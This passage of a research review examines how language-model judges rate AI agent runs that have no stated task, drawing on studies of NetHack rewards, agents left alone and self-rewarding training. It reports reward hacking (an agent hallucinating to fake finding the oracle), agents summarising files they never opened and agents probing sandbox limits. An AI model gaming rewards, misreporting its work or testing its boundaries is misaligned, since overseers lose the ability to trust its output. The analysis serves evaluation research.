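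Suppose a developer adapted the method to the budget folder. For Run A, the rough but correct note, the model might write the task as "Check the register for missing cost estimates and leave a note", and the run should pass. Run D, the polished but useless essay, should also pass, as "Write an essay on civic participation". Run B would probably pass as a summary of the proposals unless the judge checked the total. Run C is the most likely to be thrown out, because the agent changed nothing and asked for an instruction, and "read the files and ask what to do" is hardly a meaningful task.

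A filter based on describable achievements would also discard other runs that leave few traces, such as one in which an agent looks around, finds nothing that needs doing and stops. It would discard aimless browsing too, which is presumably what the developers want, but it can't easily distinguish an agent that was right to do nothing from one that made no progress.

The judge is also unreliable. Lù and colleagues tested a version of it with a newer model, and only 52.5% of the runs it accepted were successes, the lowest figure among the judges they compared. However, people had set those tasks in advance, so the agents could fail in ways that an instruction written after the run would hide. Lù and colleagues also point out that developers of such pipelines have tended to check their judges indirectly, by seeing whether the agent improves after training on the runs.

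*OS-Genesis* (2024) tries out individual buttons and menus before it has any tasks, and a model then uses the results to write tasks that would involve them. An agent attempts those tasks in new runs, which can fail. A reward model grades each run from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence, and runs with higher grades are more likely to enter the training data. Partial successes can therefore enter the training data too, but the standard is still how far the agent got with a task.

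A later system, *Explorer* (2025), starts with a rough idea for a task and revises it as the agent moves through a website. When the agent stops, one model summarises its actions as a final task description, and another checks whether the run completes that task. The agent can change direction halfway through without penalty because the description changes too, but the run must still end in something a model can describe as a completed task. Some researchers have instead rated such runs without writing a task, so the judge has to supply its own standard.

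## How models rate agents that were told to do what they want

Researchers training agents to play video games have had language models rate the agents' play without a stated goal. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, which used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, collects items and fights monsters.

### A judge that knows the game

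NetHack prints a short message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues collected these messages from recorded games and had Llama 2 70B compare them in pairs. The model summarised what it knew about NetHack, analysed the two messages, and then chose one of them or neither. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. An agent then learned to play by earning

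reward(m) = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where m is a message, r(m) is the reward model's score for it, and N(m) is the number of times it has appeared in the current game. The researchers set ε, which filters out weak preferences, and β, which controls how fast the reward shrinks with repetition. If β is 1, a message that has appeared three times earns a third of its original value. An agent that learned only from this reward reached a higher game score than one that learned from the score itself.

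The usual prompt contained hints that good play included killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues removed these hints for one test, so Llama 2 had to infer what a player should be trying to do. The resulting agent still scored well, although the one-sentence hints improved its score considerably.

A language model can therefore supply a workable purpose when nobody has stated one. But this was easy in NetHack, because players broadly agree that they should stay alive, get stronger and go deeper, and Llama 2 already had a good deal of information about the game. Llama 2 also compared single messages instead of whole runs. Some of the agent's behaviour came from the researchers' formula, which divides by N(m) and so rewards variety regardless of the model's preferences.

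Changing the prompt changed how the agent played. When Klissarov and colleagues told the model to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the resulting agent collected 106% more gold than the one from the prompt without hints. Telling the model to prefer combat produced 150% more kills, but telling it to prefer going down the dungeon produced only 17% more descents. Perhaps the model's preferences already favoured descending, though descents may also be harder to increase.

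Rewording the prompt could change what the agent learned, even when the meaning stayed nearly the same. In one task, the agent also earned points for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With the default prompt, it learned to kill a yellow mold, eat its corpse and hallucinate until a nearby monster looked like the oracle, which the program accepted as success. With the reworded prompt, it learned to go down and look for the real oracle. The two prompts' ratings may not have differed much, because small differences in the model's preferences can grow during training. When the task was to maximise the game score, the rewording made no significant difference.

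### The same method without a shared purpose

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) applied the method in settings that do not supply a purpose. One was BabyAI, a small grid world with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. Each episode has a mission, such as going to a ball or unlocking a door, but Dai and colleagues hid it because they wanted to train agents that were not tied to any particular goal.

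An agent explored the grid. The researchers then took 5,000 pairs of segments from its exploration and turned each segment into text that listed the visible objects, their distances and the agent's action at each step. The language model DeepSeek-R1 70B chose the better segment in each pair or declared a tie. Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to having a judge rank agent behaviour without knowing the task.

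In 78.8% of its answers, the model used words such as "goal", "mission" or "goto task", although it had not seen the mission. In one pair of segments, the agent saw the same objects in both, but it did nothing in one and tried to pick up the object in front of it in the other. The model preferred the segment in which the agent did nothing, because picking up an object "isn't necessary for a goto task".

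Dai and colleagues call this a hallucinated task and point out that the verdict is backwards if the mission was to pick something up. However, the pair comes from a training stage named GoToLocal, so the judge's guess may well have been right. "Goto" is also part of the benchmark's vocabulary, and the judge may have recognised BabyAI from its training data. Either way, the agent took at most one action, which gave the judge little reason to infer this task from its behaviour. The judge seems to have taken the task from the setting and then scored the action against it, which does not quite fit the inferred-purpose account.

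The 78.8% figure is also based on the words that answers contain. It would presumably include an answer that says "without knowing the goal, neither is better", so the share of answers that assumed a task could be lower.

Dai and colleagues found one standard that the model applied without a task: agents should not walk into walls. The model mentioned collisions in 77.5% of its answers. Collisions, like the loops in *AgentRewardBench*, look bad whatever the agent is trying to do, but they were too rare for the BabyAI agent to learn much from them.

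Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the preferences, and it predicted held-out preferences with 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance. They conclude that such preferences cannot guide an agent that has no task, because its behaviour is better or worse only relative to a goal. This is close to Geach's view that nothing is simply a good event.

The failure could simply mean that the reward model received the grid but not the agent's action. The two segments in the example differ only in that action, so without it the model could not have learned from such pairs, even if the judge had applied one purpose consistently. To separate these explanations, one could check whether the judge gives the same verdict when given a pair twice, and whether it assumes the same mission across pairs.

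Dai and colleagues think the original method worked because a judge can recognise that losing health is bad and gaining resources is good without knowing the specific task. (They say the game was Crafter, but Klissarov and colleagues used NetHack.) BabyAI has few events of that kind. If they are right, a judge's default purpose should be clearest in settings where nearly every goal requires the same things. The budget folder is slightly like this, since almost any official would want correct totals, but officials could reasonably disagree about whether an agent should leave them an unrequested note.

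A later version of the method, *SENSEI* (2025), gives the model a criterion. Researchers had GPT-4 compare images from an environment by how interesting they were, then trained a reward model on its preferences. An agent exploring without a task earned this reward and another for reaching situations where its own predictions were uncertain. The word "interesting" replaces the missing goal, but GPT-4 still has to decide what is interesting in a given environment, so its own assumptions can still affect the reward.

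### What agents do when nobody gives them a task

Most of these games had a goal, even if the judge did not see it. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied agents without one. He ran six models three times each, with a prompt telling the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the note the agent wrote at the end of each cycle became the input for the next. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave only minimal replies.

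Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, including all the GPT-5 and o3 runs, the agent invented a project and worked on it. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ants that mark bad routes with a "negative pheromone", wrote a simulation of it, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code, which it could not run. In another seven, including all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. In the remaining four, the agent ran experiments on itself. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its stored description of itself.

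Three runs per model is a small sample, and the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which must have discouraged it from stopping. But the consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus suggests that a model acting as a judge might reward agents for doing what it does with its own free time, such as working on a project or philosophizing.

Szeider had the models rate one another's runs for inner experience, not merit. After the tenth cycle, he replaced the agent's model with another, which inherited the whole history as if it were its own. He then asked the new model for an honest self-report on a ten-point scale. At level 1, there is nothing it is like to be the system. At level 6, experiences belong to a subject, and at level 10, the system has an inner life as rich as a mature human's. He told the model to choose the highest level that was clearly true, or the lower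 of two if it was unsure.

Six models each rated all 18 histories, for a total of 108 ratings. The table shows the average rating each model gave and the average its own histories received, calculated from Szeider's published averages.

| Model | Average rating given | Average rating received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
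| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Szeider reports a correlation of only 0.23 between raters, and the same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it. Grok gave its own histories an average of 1.0 but Claude Sonnet's 9.3, so a long record full of talk about experience could apparently also change its rating.

We can't infer a default purpose from these ratings. A model that answers 1 may think the run was excellent work by a system without experiences, or it may be repeating what its developer trained it to say about AI consciousness, regardless of the history. The ratings do show that models can rate the same history very differently even when they use the same written scale, and a bare request for a score would give them even less shared guidance. To test whether models reward the kind of run they tend to produce, a researcher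 could reuse the 18 histories, keep the rater separate from the agent, and ask how well the agent had done.

A judge could also score a run against a goal the agent set for itself. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent from Qwen3-4B that writes down a task before it starts work. Left alone for many runs, it made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. It solved these tasks very well, but they are standard programming exercises, and it sometimes repeated one because it had not recorded doing it before.

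An agent that chooses its own task can always choose an easy one, so a judge that scored each run against that task would give high marks to an agent that repeatedly wrote palindrome checkers. Nachkov and colleagues describe evaluating agents that set their own tasks as an open challenge, and they report qualitative observations without scores.

### Agents with real work in front of them

Szeider's setup contained nothing that needed doing, whereas the agents that Kozachek and Srivastava studied had folders of work. Each of the four folders modelled a recurring job in public services: a city's participatory budget, ward staffing in a hospital, a college's course catalogue, and the monitoring of waterways. An expert in each field checked that the records were plausible. The folders contained pending reviews, gaps in the data and other problems that an agent could find by comparing files. The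 researchers could check whether these problems had been resolved correctly.

Ten models each ran 15 times in every folder under each of four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Three of the prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Only the agent changed anything in a folder, so a file that appeared late in a run could not be a reaction to an outside event.

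Agents given the open-ended prompts read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. Agents given the summary task produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%, which means many of them summarised files they had not opened. A judge that rewards visible completion would score these summaries higher than a careful reading that ended without a document.

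Kozachek and Srivastava used fixed rules, not a judge, to classify how the open-ended runs ended:

| How the run ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No file written by the turn or time limit | 80.3% |
| Agent read at least five records and stopped without writing | 2.7% |
| Only empty, generic or trivial files | 6.3% |
| At least one file with checkable content, none of it wrong | 9.3% |
| At least one file that contradicts the records | 1.4% |

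Real runs without a task are therefore much less varied than the four invented ones. Most resemble Run C, except that the agent never stops, and agents spent 27.3% of all turns re-reading files. A judge that scores completion would give most of these runs the same low mark, while one that scores conduct could separate them further, for example by whether the agent kept re-reading or recognised that it was finished.

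In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. The software gave agents no way to contact a user, so Kozachek and Srivastava's results record these agents as inactive, even if they would have asked for guidance. A judge that saw only the actions would make the same mistake. A judge that also read the reasoning could distinguish agents that wanted guidance from those that acted aimlessly, but it would still have to decide whether wanting guidance was a good response to "Do what you want."

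Output varied far more between models than between folders. Under the open-ended prompts, Gemma 3 12B never produced anything, while Apertus 8B produced something in 90.0% of runs. But more than half of Apertus's runs ended with only boilerplate, so its lead depends on counting empty or generic files as production.

Kozachek had earlier run the same ten models 1,000 times in a nearly empty sandbox. The open-ended runs there produced something 16.0% of the time, close to the 18.7% in the folders, so having real work available did not make the agents as a group clearly more productive. It did reduce how often they tested the limits of their environment, for example by trying blocked software, from 0.87 turns per run to 0.34.

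The sandbox study also used a judge model. Four people labelled what agents did in each turn, such as exploring or creating a file, and agreed closely. Kozachek and Srivastava report that a calibrated judge model reached an accuracy of 0.82. This result comes from a check of the labelling scheme, and a judge can correctly label a turn as "exploration" without assessing whether the agent should have been exploring.

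### Fixed questions in place of a task

A researcher can have the judge answer the same specific questions about every run instead of giving an overall score. Kozachek and Srivastava tried this with seven practitioners, each with a doctorate in information systems and a dissertation on applied AI in one of the four fields. The model rater was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the first round, the practitioners and the model applied nine labels to the turns of 30 runs. They agreed almost perfectly on four labels, which the researchers set aside. Each of the other five combined cases that an employer would treat differently. "Boundary probing", for instance, could mean a blocked import or an attempt to read passwords. The practitioners split these five labels into nine more specific fields, including misalignment, system security and the substance of any files the agent wrote. In a second round, they rated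 289 runs, 59 of which were rated by two people.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of runs but would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.5. Correcting for chance matters when problems are rare, because two raters who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree even if they judge carelessly. Kozachek and Srivastava aimed for a κ of at least 0.61.

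Agreement between the model and the practitioners reached that target on seven of the nine fields, with a κ of 0.85 for misalignment. It fell short on system security (0.30) and substance (0.41), where the practitioners also disagreed with each other (κ of 0.12 and 0.36).

Substance is the field closest to a judgement of merit. The model agreed with a person on it slightly more than two people agreed with each other, although the human figure comes from only 59 runs. The low agreement need not reflect a flaw in the model, because if practitioners in these fields cannot agree on whether an unrequested file has substance, there may be no shared human standard to match. The five-point scale also came from research on the specificity of companies' risk disclosures, and a very specific file can still be useless.

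Kozachek and Srivastava also tried to make the judgement more objective by counting up to ten checkable details in each file. When both methods used three levels, agreement was worse for the counts (κ = 0.22) than for the original ratings (κ = 0.35). They decided to check files against the records instead.

The researchers describe all these κ values as calibration results. They revised parts of the rating scheme after seeing the ratings, then ran the model again on the same runs. This raised κ from 0.50 to 0.63 for the field describing which work roles a run was relevant to. Agreement on new runs could be lower.

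Tools for auditing AI models use fixed questions in a similar way. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has a judge model score each transcript on a list of dimensions, such as deception, instead of on how well the agent did a task. The judge can check whether an agent deceived somebody without knowing exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve, and it can apply the same question to thousands of unrelated runs.

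Some dimensions, such as whether deleting a file did any harm, still depend on the task. The dimensions also cover only what their designers thought of. None of the four budget runs contains an attempt to deceive anyone or seize new powers, so an audit for such behaviour would probably score them all about the same. Those scores would be correct but would not help an official choose between the rough note and the polished essay. If a developer asks the judge for one overall score, the judge has to assume a purpose again to decide how much each dimension counts.

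### A university that preferred the quieter model

Kozachek and Srivastava's university had to choose a model for an assistant that advises on admissions. Data-protection rules and a preference for open European models narrowed the candidates to models such as Apertus 8B and Mistral Small. Apertus had a production rate of 90.0% in open-ended runs, compared with 3.3% for Mistral.

The university gave models no credit for producing output. It treated invalid actions, boundary probing and files that contradicted the records as failures, and boilerplate as a drawback. Mistral did best by these standards, and the university deployed it. It took no invalid actions, wrote no boilerplate or contradictory files, and rarely probed boundaries. When it had no task, it tended to say that it needed an instruction.

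This choice gives up some useful work. Claude Sonnet 4, which is not on the shortlist, wrote useful, correct files more often than any other model, in 37.2% of its open-ended runs, but it also wrote a contradicting file in 13.3%. An employer with time to check drafts might still prefer it, but would have good reason not to if staff are expected to trust whatever is in the folder.

Mistral's clean record is also less impressive because it produced something in only about six of its 180 open-ended runs, so it had few chances to get a figure wrong. The test shows that Mistral is unlikely to fill a folder with mistakes when nobody gives it a task. It is much weaker evidence of how accurately Mistral would answer students' questions, which is most of what an admissions assistant does.

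The same runs could have supported a different ranking if the university had wanted an assistant that takes the initiative. The university had to state which outcomes counted as failures before it could draw conclusions from the results. A judge asked only to pick the best model would have decided this without saying so, and someone who read only the scores might have mistaken Apertus's output for diligence.

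### Scoring a run by what it makes possible

There is also a way to evaluate a run with no task that does not need a judge's opinion. For *Look Before You Leap* (2026), researchers placed agents in three environments without instructions, let them explore for up to 100 steps, and measured how much they discovered. They then measured how much this exploration helped with real tasks:

gain = success rate after exploring − success rate without exploring

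A researcher could let an agent explore the budget folder freely, then ask it to find the proposals that lack cost estimates. If it did better than an agent that hadn't explored the folder, the exploration was useful, even if it produced no file. The agent in Run C might do well on this test, although its run looks empty to a judge that scores completion. The agent in Run D might do badly, since writing an essay on civic participation requires little knowledge of the register.

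This measure also assumes a purpose, because someone has to choose the later tasks. But that choice is visible, and other people can object to it or try different tasks. The measure would also miss the value of a note that an official could have used immediately.

In *Look Before You Leap*, the agents built on open models explored little. For one of them, Qwen3-4B, further training that rewarded task completion reduced average coverage of the environments from 28.5% to 18.8%.

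## How post-training could set the default purpose

Post-training can change how a model acts without a task, as it did with Qwen3-4B, and it might also change how a model scores other agents' runs. Most judge models have learned from human raters, other models' scores and written descriptions of good behaviour, and some also from examples of judging. Any of these could teach a judge what to reward when its prompt gives no criteria.

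### Raters' instructions and people's choices

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked the model's outputs under written instructions that defined helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When labelling training data, they prioritised helpfulness to the user. In borderline cases, they had to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

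These instructions favour helpfulness to an imagined user, since raters had to imagine being someone who wanted help. Under them, a request for clarification also counted as helpful when the user's instruction was too confusing, which could favour Run C in the budget folder, where the agent read the files and asked for an instruction. But this evidence comes only from the written instructions, and they left much to individual taste, since raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

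Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied what people choose without such instructions. They sampled about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two chatbots and pick the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers on nearly all of 29 properties, such as clarity, politeness and the number of severe errors, and a program counted the words. Li and colleagues then fitted the formula

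P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

where each φ is +1 if A does better on that property, −1 if B does, and 0 if they tie. Each α is a weight estimated from the choices, and σ(α) is the probability that an answer wins if it does better on that property alone.

In answers to requests for advice, people most favoured rich information, length and good formatting. An answer whose only advantage was fewer severe errors won 62.9% of the time, while having fewer minor errors made no difference. A judge with these preferences would probably score Run D, the long, polished essay, generously and might not penalise Run B's wrong total much.

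Run C is harder to classify. People disliked answers that admitted limits, but when a question was unclear, they liked answers that clarified what the user wanted. The agent's message that it needs an instruction could count as admitting a limit or as trying to clarify what the user wants.

This evidence for stylistic preferences is correlational, since nobody changed one property of an answer while keeping the others fixed. But it does suggest how a judge with no task could come to apply those preferences. Bradley-Terry training doesn't penalise a reward model for ignoring the prompt, and a preference for length can be applied just as easily without one.

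### A point for sounding like an assistant

Developers can replace the human raters with a model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model write answers, score them and train on its own scores. The scoring rubric awards up to five points, one for each criterion. The first two points are for relevance and for covering much of the question. The third is for answering the question's basic elements usefully, whether or not the answer seems to come from an AI assistant. The fourth requires an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective" that is also direct, comprehensive, well organised and helpful. The fifth is for an expert answer that an AI assistant has tailored to the question.

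A correct and useful answer in the style of an encyclopaedia can therefore score only three points. Suppose the model writes four equally correct explanations of compound interest, and the one that speaks to the user like a chatbot gets five points while the encyclopaedic one gets three. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and applies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the first more likely relative to the second. The updated model then writes and scores the next set of answers, so a preference for answers that sound like a chatbot could grow with each round.

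The effect should weaken once all the answers sound like an assistant's, because the rubric's wording about assistants can no longer distinguish them. Answers can keep getting longer, however. The table covers three versions of the model, which is built on Llama 2 70B. Yuan and colleagues trained the first version on human-written examples and each later one on scores from the version before it. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the last column shows how often the model ranked two answers as people had.

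| Version | Average answer length | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Second | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Third | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

Answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that this may have contributed to the higher win rate. The rubric's wording about assistants may not have caused the longer answers, because the same criterion also asks for a comprehensive answer. Testing this would require training a second model with the references to an AI assistant deleted from the rubric. Without that comparison, we know what the developers rewarded and what happened afterwards, but not whether the wording about assistants was the cause.

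The rubric favours stylistic tastes more than tidy assistant conduct, because it doesn't cover how an agent works. A judge that had learned it might give three points to Run A, the rough but correct note, and four to Run B. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which trains a model to judge its own judgements, uses the same rubric prompt, and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) repeats the wording about the assistant's perspective.

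*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with smaller models. Over three rounds, the average answer from Mistral-7B-Instruct grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The model's win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but most of that gain came from longer answers, since the length-corrected win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

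They also checked whether a model's judgements match what training has taught it to write. DPO implies a reward for every answer:

r(x, y) = β log[π_new(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

Here π_new is the probability the trained model gives to answer y, π_ref is the probability a reference model gives to it, and β is a scaling factor. An answer that training has made more likely gets a higher reward. If training had given the model one standard for both writing and judging, the answer with the highest implied reward should usually also get the model's highest explicit score.

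In Mistral-7B, the implied reward and the judge disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. They disagreed nearly as often on pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on. The implied reward usually reproduces the labels on those pairs, so Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to changes in the judge between rounds.

This is evidence against assuming that a model trained to write like an assistant will also reward other agents for doing so. But Mistral-7B's explicit judgements were right only about half the time on RewardBench, even with ties excluded, so a disagreement rate near 50% may mostly be noise. A stronger model could show a closer link between what it writes and what it rewards.

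### A judge with one general principle

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model gives feedback based on a list of written principles. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues reduced the list to one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest dialogue models they trained this way became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power. More detailed lists still gave better control over specific harms.

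The feedback model must have supplied most of the standard itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares interpreting AI principles with interpreting law, draws on Kundu and colleagues to argue that a model learns the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data. Perspectives common in that data may then count for more, and developers may have trouble noticing this before deployment.

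This is the closest AI feedback comes to a judge without criteria. The experiment compared different constitutions, but it measured how harmful the trained assistants were, not which runs the feedback model would reward. The feedback model also judged dialogues, so it could see what a user had asked for. A shared idea of how an assistant should behave best explains the results, and that idea would favour conduct over visibly completing a task. In the budget folder, the principle might count against an agent that deleted public records, but it does little to help a judge choose between a rough note and a request for instructions.

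### Behaviour specifications

Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its late-2025 versions, limits the assistant to goals that follow from its instructions and from the specification itself. It adds that agents should stay within an agreed scope and control side effects. A judge that applied these rules to the budget folder would probably favour Run C, because nobody asked for a summary or an essay. It might accept Run A's note as a small and useful step, or mark the run down because the agent had no instruction to leave one.

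Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on a person's underlying goals and unstated standards, so it could favour Run A. It also uses the example of a conscientious professional, who works carefully even if nobody will check, reports honestly on the work and stays within the authorised scope. Run B fails that standard because its total is wrong, even if it looks finished. The constitution also approves of an agent bringing its work to an orderly close if activity continues after the substantive work is done. A judge looking for visible completion might mark this down as giving up.

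A judge could learn a specification through training. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Training a model on such rankings involves comparing responses by the constitution's standards, which is close to what a judge does.

The two documents favour conduct and helpfulness, and neither supports rewarding a run just because it looks complete. However, they don't establish how a model trained on them would score runs. Both mainly describe what a model should do as an assistant, and a model that reliably asks for missing instructions could still give another agent a low score for asking. To test whether training on a specification changes a model's scoring, a researcher could train one copy of the model on the specification and another on unrelated text of the same length, then have both score the same runs.

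### Training a model to judge

Some developers train models specifically to judge. Yuan and colleagues did this before the first round of self-rewarding. They had a model write evaluations of answers that people had ranked, and kept only the evaluations whose scores gave the same ranking. This gave them 1,630 examples.

One version of Llama 2 70B was trained on 3,200 examples of how to follow instructions, and another was trained on those plus examples of judging. The first agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time, and the second 78.7%. This controlled comparison shows that a small amount of training can change a judge's verdicts considerably.

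The prompt's wording had an even larger effect. When the version without judging examples used a different five-point rubric, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points, its agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. A figure that far below 50% probably reflects many tied scores. A researcher who wants to know what training contributed to a judge's default would therefore have to keep the prompt identical.

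Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, used reinforcement learning to train a judge on about 21,000 human choices between pairs of answers. The judge reads one answer at a time, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. For each pair, it does this several times for the answer people chose and several times for the one they rejected. In one version of the method, each score for the chosen answer earns

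reward = share of the rejected answer's scores that it beats

Suppose the chosen answer's scores are 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the rejected answer's are 8, 7, 6 and 5. Each of the chosen answer's scores is rewarded by the fraction of the rejected answer's scores it exceeds, so the 9 gets 1, the 8 gets 0.75, the 7 gets 0.5 and the 6 gets 0.25. Training makes the critique and score that got 1 more likely and those that got 0.25 less likely. For the rejected answer, lower scores get higher rewards.

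The judge's prompt favours helpfulness to the user. It covers instruction following, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity and safety, and an answer must fully satisfy the user's intent to score 8 or more. But apart from a small penalty for using the wrong format, the reward depends only on the order of the scores. A judge could learn to give longer answers higher scores and justify them in terms of accuracy, and training would reward it whenever people had chosen the longer answer. The prompt includes an instruction not to let length bias the score, but the reward doesn't measure whether the judge follows it.

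Each comparison also involves two answers to the same request, so training doesn't directly teach the judge how to score runs that took on different work, or runs where the field for the user's request is empty. The judge may still score these runs by whether a user would be satisfied. That is my best guess based on its training prompt, but Song and colleagues tested the judge only on answers to visible requests.

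### Preferences that alignment leaves in place

All these routes depend on post-training changing what a judge prefers. Li and colleagues found less change than one might expect. Besides people's choices, they collected those of 32 models, including pretrained models and aligned versions, which developers had trained to follow instructions or match preferences. They gave every model the question and both answers, followed by the prompt "which better addresses the user's query?" They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" as the next word, and averaged the results over both orders of the answers. This method works even for a pretrained model that has never learned to act as a judge.

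They fitted the 29 weights for each model and calculated the correlation between one model's weights and another's, averaged over different kinds of question. The table compares each pretrained model with its aligned versions. The gap is the average difference between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B", so a larger gap means a firmer choice.

| Pretrained model | Similarity to aligned versions | Gap when pretrained | Gap when aligned |
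|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 3.03 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.47 | 1.99 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | 0.68 | 4.06 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.76 | 2.93 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.96 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.96 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Yi 6B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 2.89 |
| Yi 34B | 0.94 | 1.98 | 3.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 5.46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 1.01 | 7.61 |

With one exception, alignment largely preserved the pattern of preferences but made the choices much firmer. For Llama 2 70B, the average gap corresponded to odds of about 2 to 1 before alignment and 58 to 1 afterwards. If the same happened with agent runs, post-training would turn any slight preference a pretrained model had for the finished-looking Run B into a confident verdict.

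However, an aligned model was only a little more similar to its own pretrained version than to other models of about its size. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters had an average similarity of 0.83 to one another, and those with more than 30 billion had 0.88, regardless of who made them. Perhaps most models share a rough idea of a good answer, which they could have picked up from pretraining text.

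The shared prompt could also explain part of the agreement. It gave the models the purpose of addressing the user's query. Any model that understood this purpose would tend to reward relevance and correctness. Differences in what models reward by default might appear only when the prompt states no purpose.

Llama 2 7B, the exception, may be the most informative case. The formula predicted only 63% of its choices, compared with about 80% for most models, and Li and colleagues suggest that it had no consistent preference. Post-training may have given it one. A pretrained model could be similarly inconsistent when it judges unfamiliar material, such as a long agent run with no task, and post-training would then have more room to set the default.

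### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already gone through pretraining and often instruction training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much the starting model still influences the reward model, using ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They scored every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom".

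To measure this more broadly, they used 54 versions of the prompt and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "family" and "friends"). Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. Llama and Gemma showed the same differences in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training, and so did their purely pretrained versions.

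The comparison of existing reward models is correlational, because their developers used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT, using the same preference data, settings and Bradley-Terry formula for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the difference between the models was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and levelled off about a third of the way through without disappearing.

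Training on more preferences reduced the differences between models. Models built on Llama and Gemma needed roughly 100,000 preferences to become similar, and models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Two reward models from other researchers still differed clearly after more than 630,000 preferences, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities and may also have preserved its values.

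This is the best controlled evidence that the same preference training can produce different judges. The cause is a little less certain than the paper's title suggests, because both starting models had already been instruction-trained at Meta or Google. The experiment shows that the starting model matters, and pretraining is the likely source of the difference because the pretrained versions show a similar pattern.

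The values in question are also far from the four candidate purposes. A judge that favors "success" need not reward finished work, and one that favors "family" need not reward help to people. Nor does preferring "Freedom" to "Love" as a one-word answer mean that a judge will score Run B above Run A. The findings still apply to agent runs as a caution about method. If two judges built on different models disagree about a no-task run, we can't simply attribute the difference to their post-training.

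### A comparison that could settle the cause

A researcher could give several copies of one pretrained model different post-training, then have them all judge the same runs with no stated task. The table lists possible recipes and the change to expect from each in the budget folder if it influences the default.

| Post-training recipe | Expected change in preferences |
|---|---|
| Choices by raters told to put the user first | Run A gains |
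| Choices by people without instructions | Run D gains |
| Scores from the self-rewarding rubric | Runs B and D gain on Run A |
| The same rubric without the references to an AI assistant | Runs B and D gain less |
| Examples and rankings based on a behaviour specification | Run C gains |
| Practice at judging with the user's request visible | Run A gains, if the judge checks facts |

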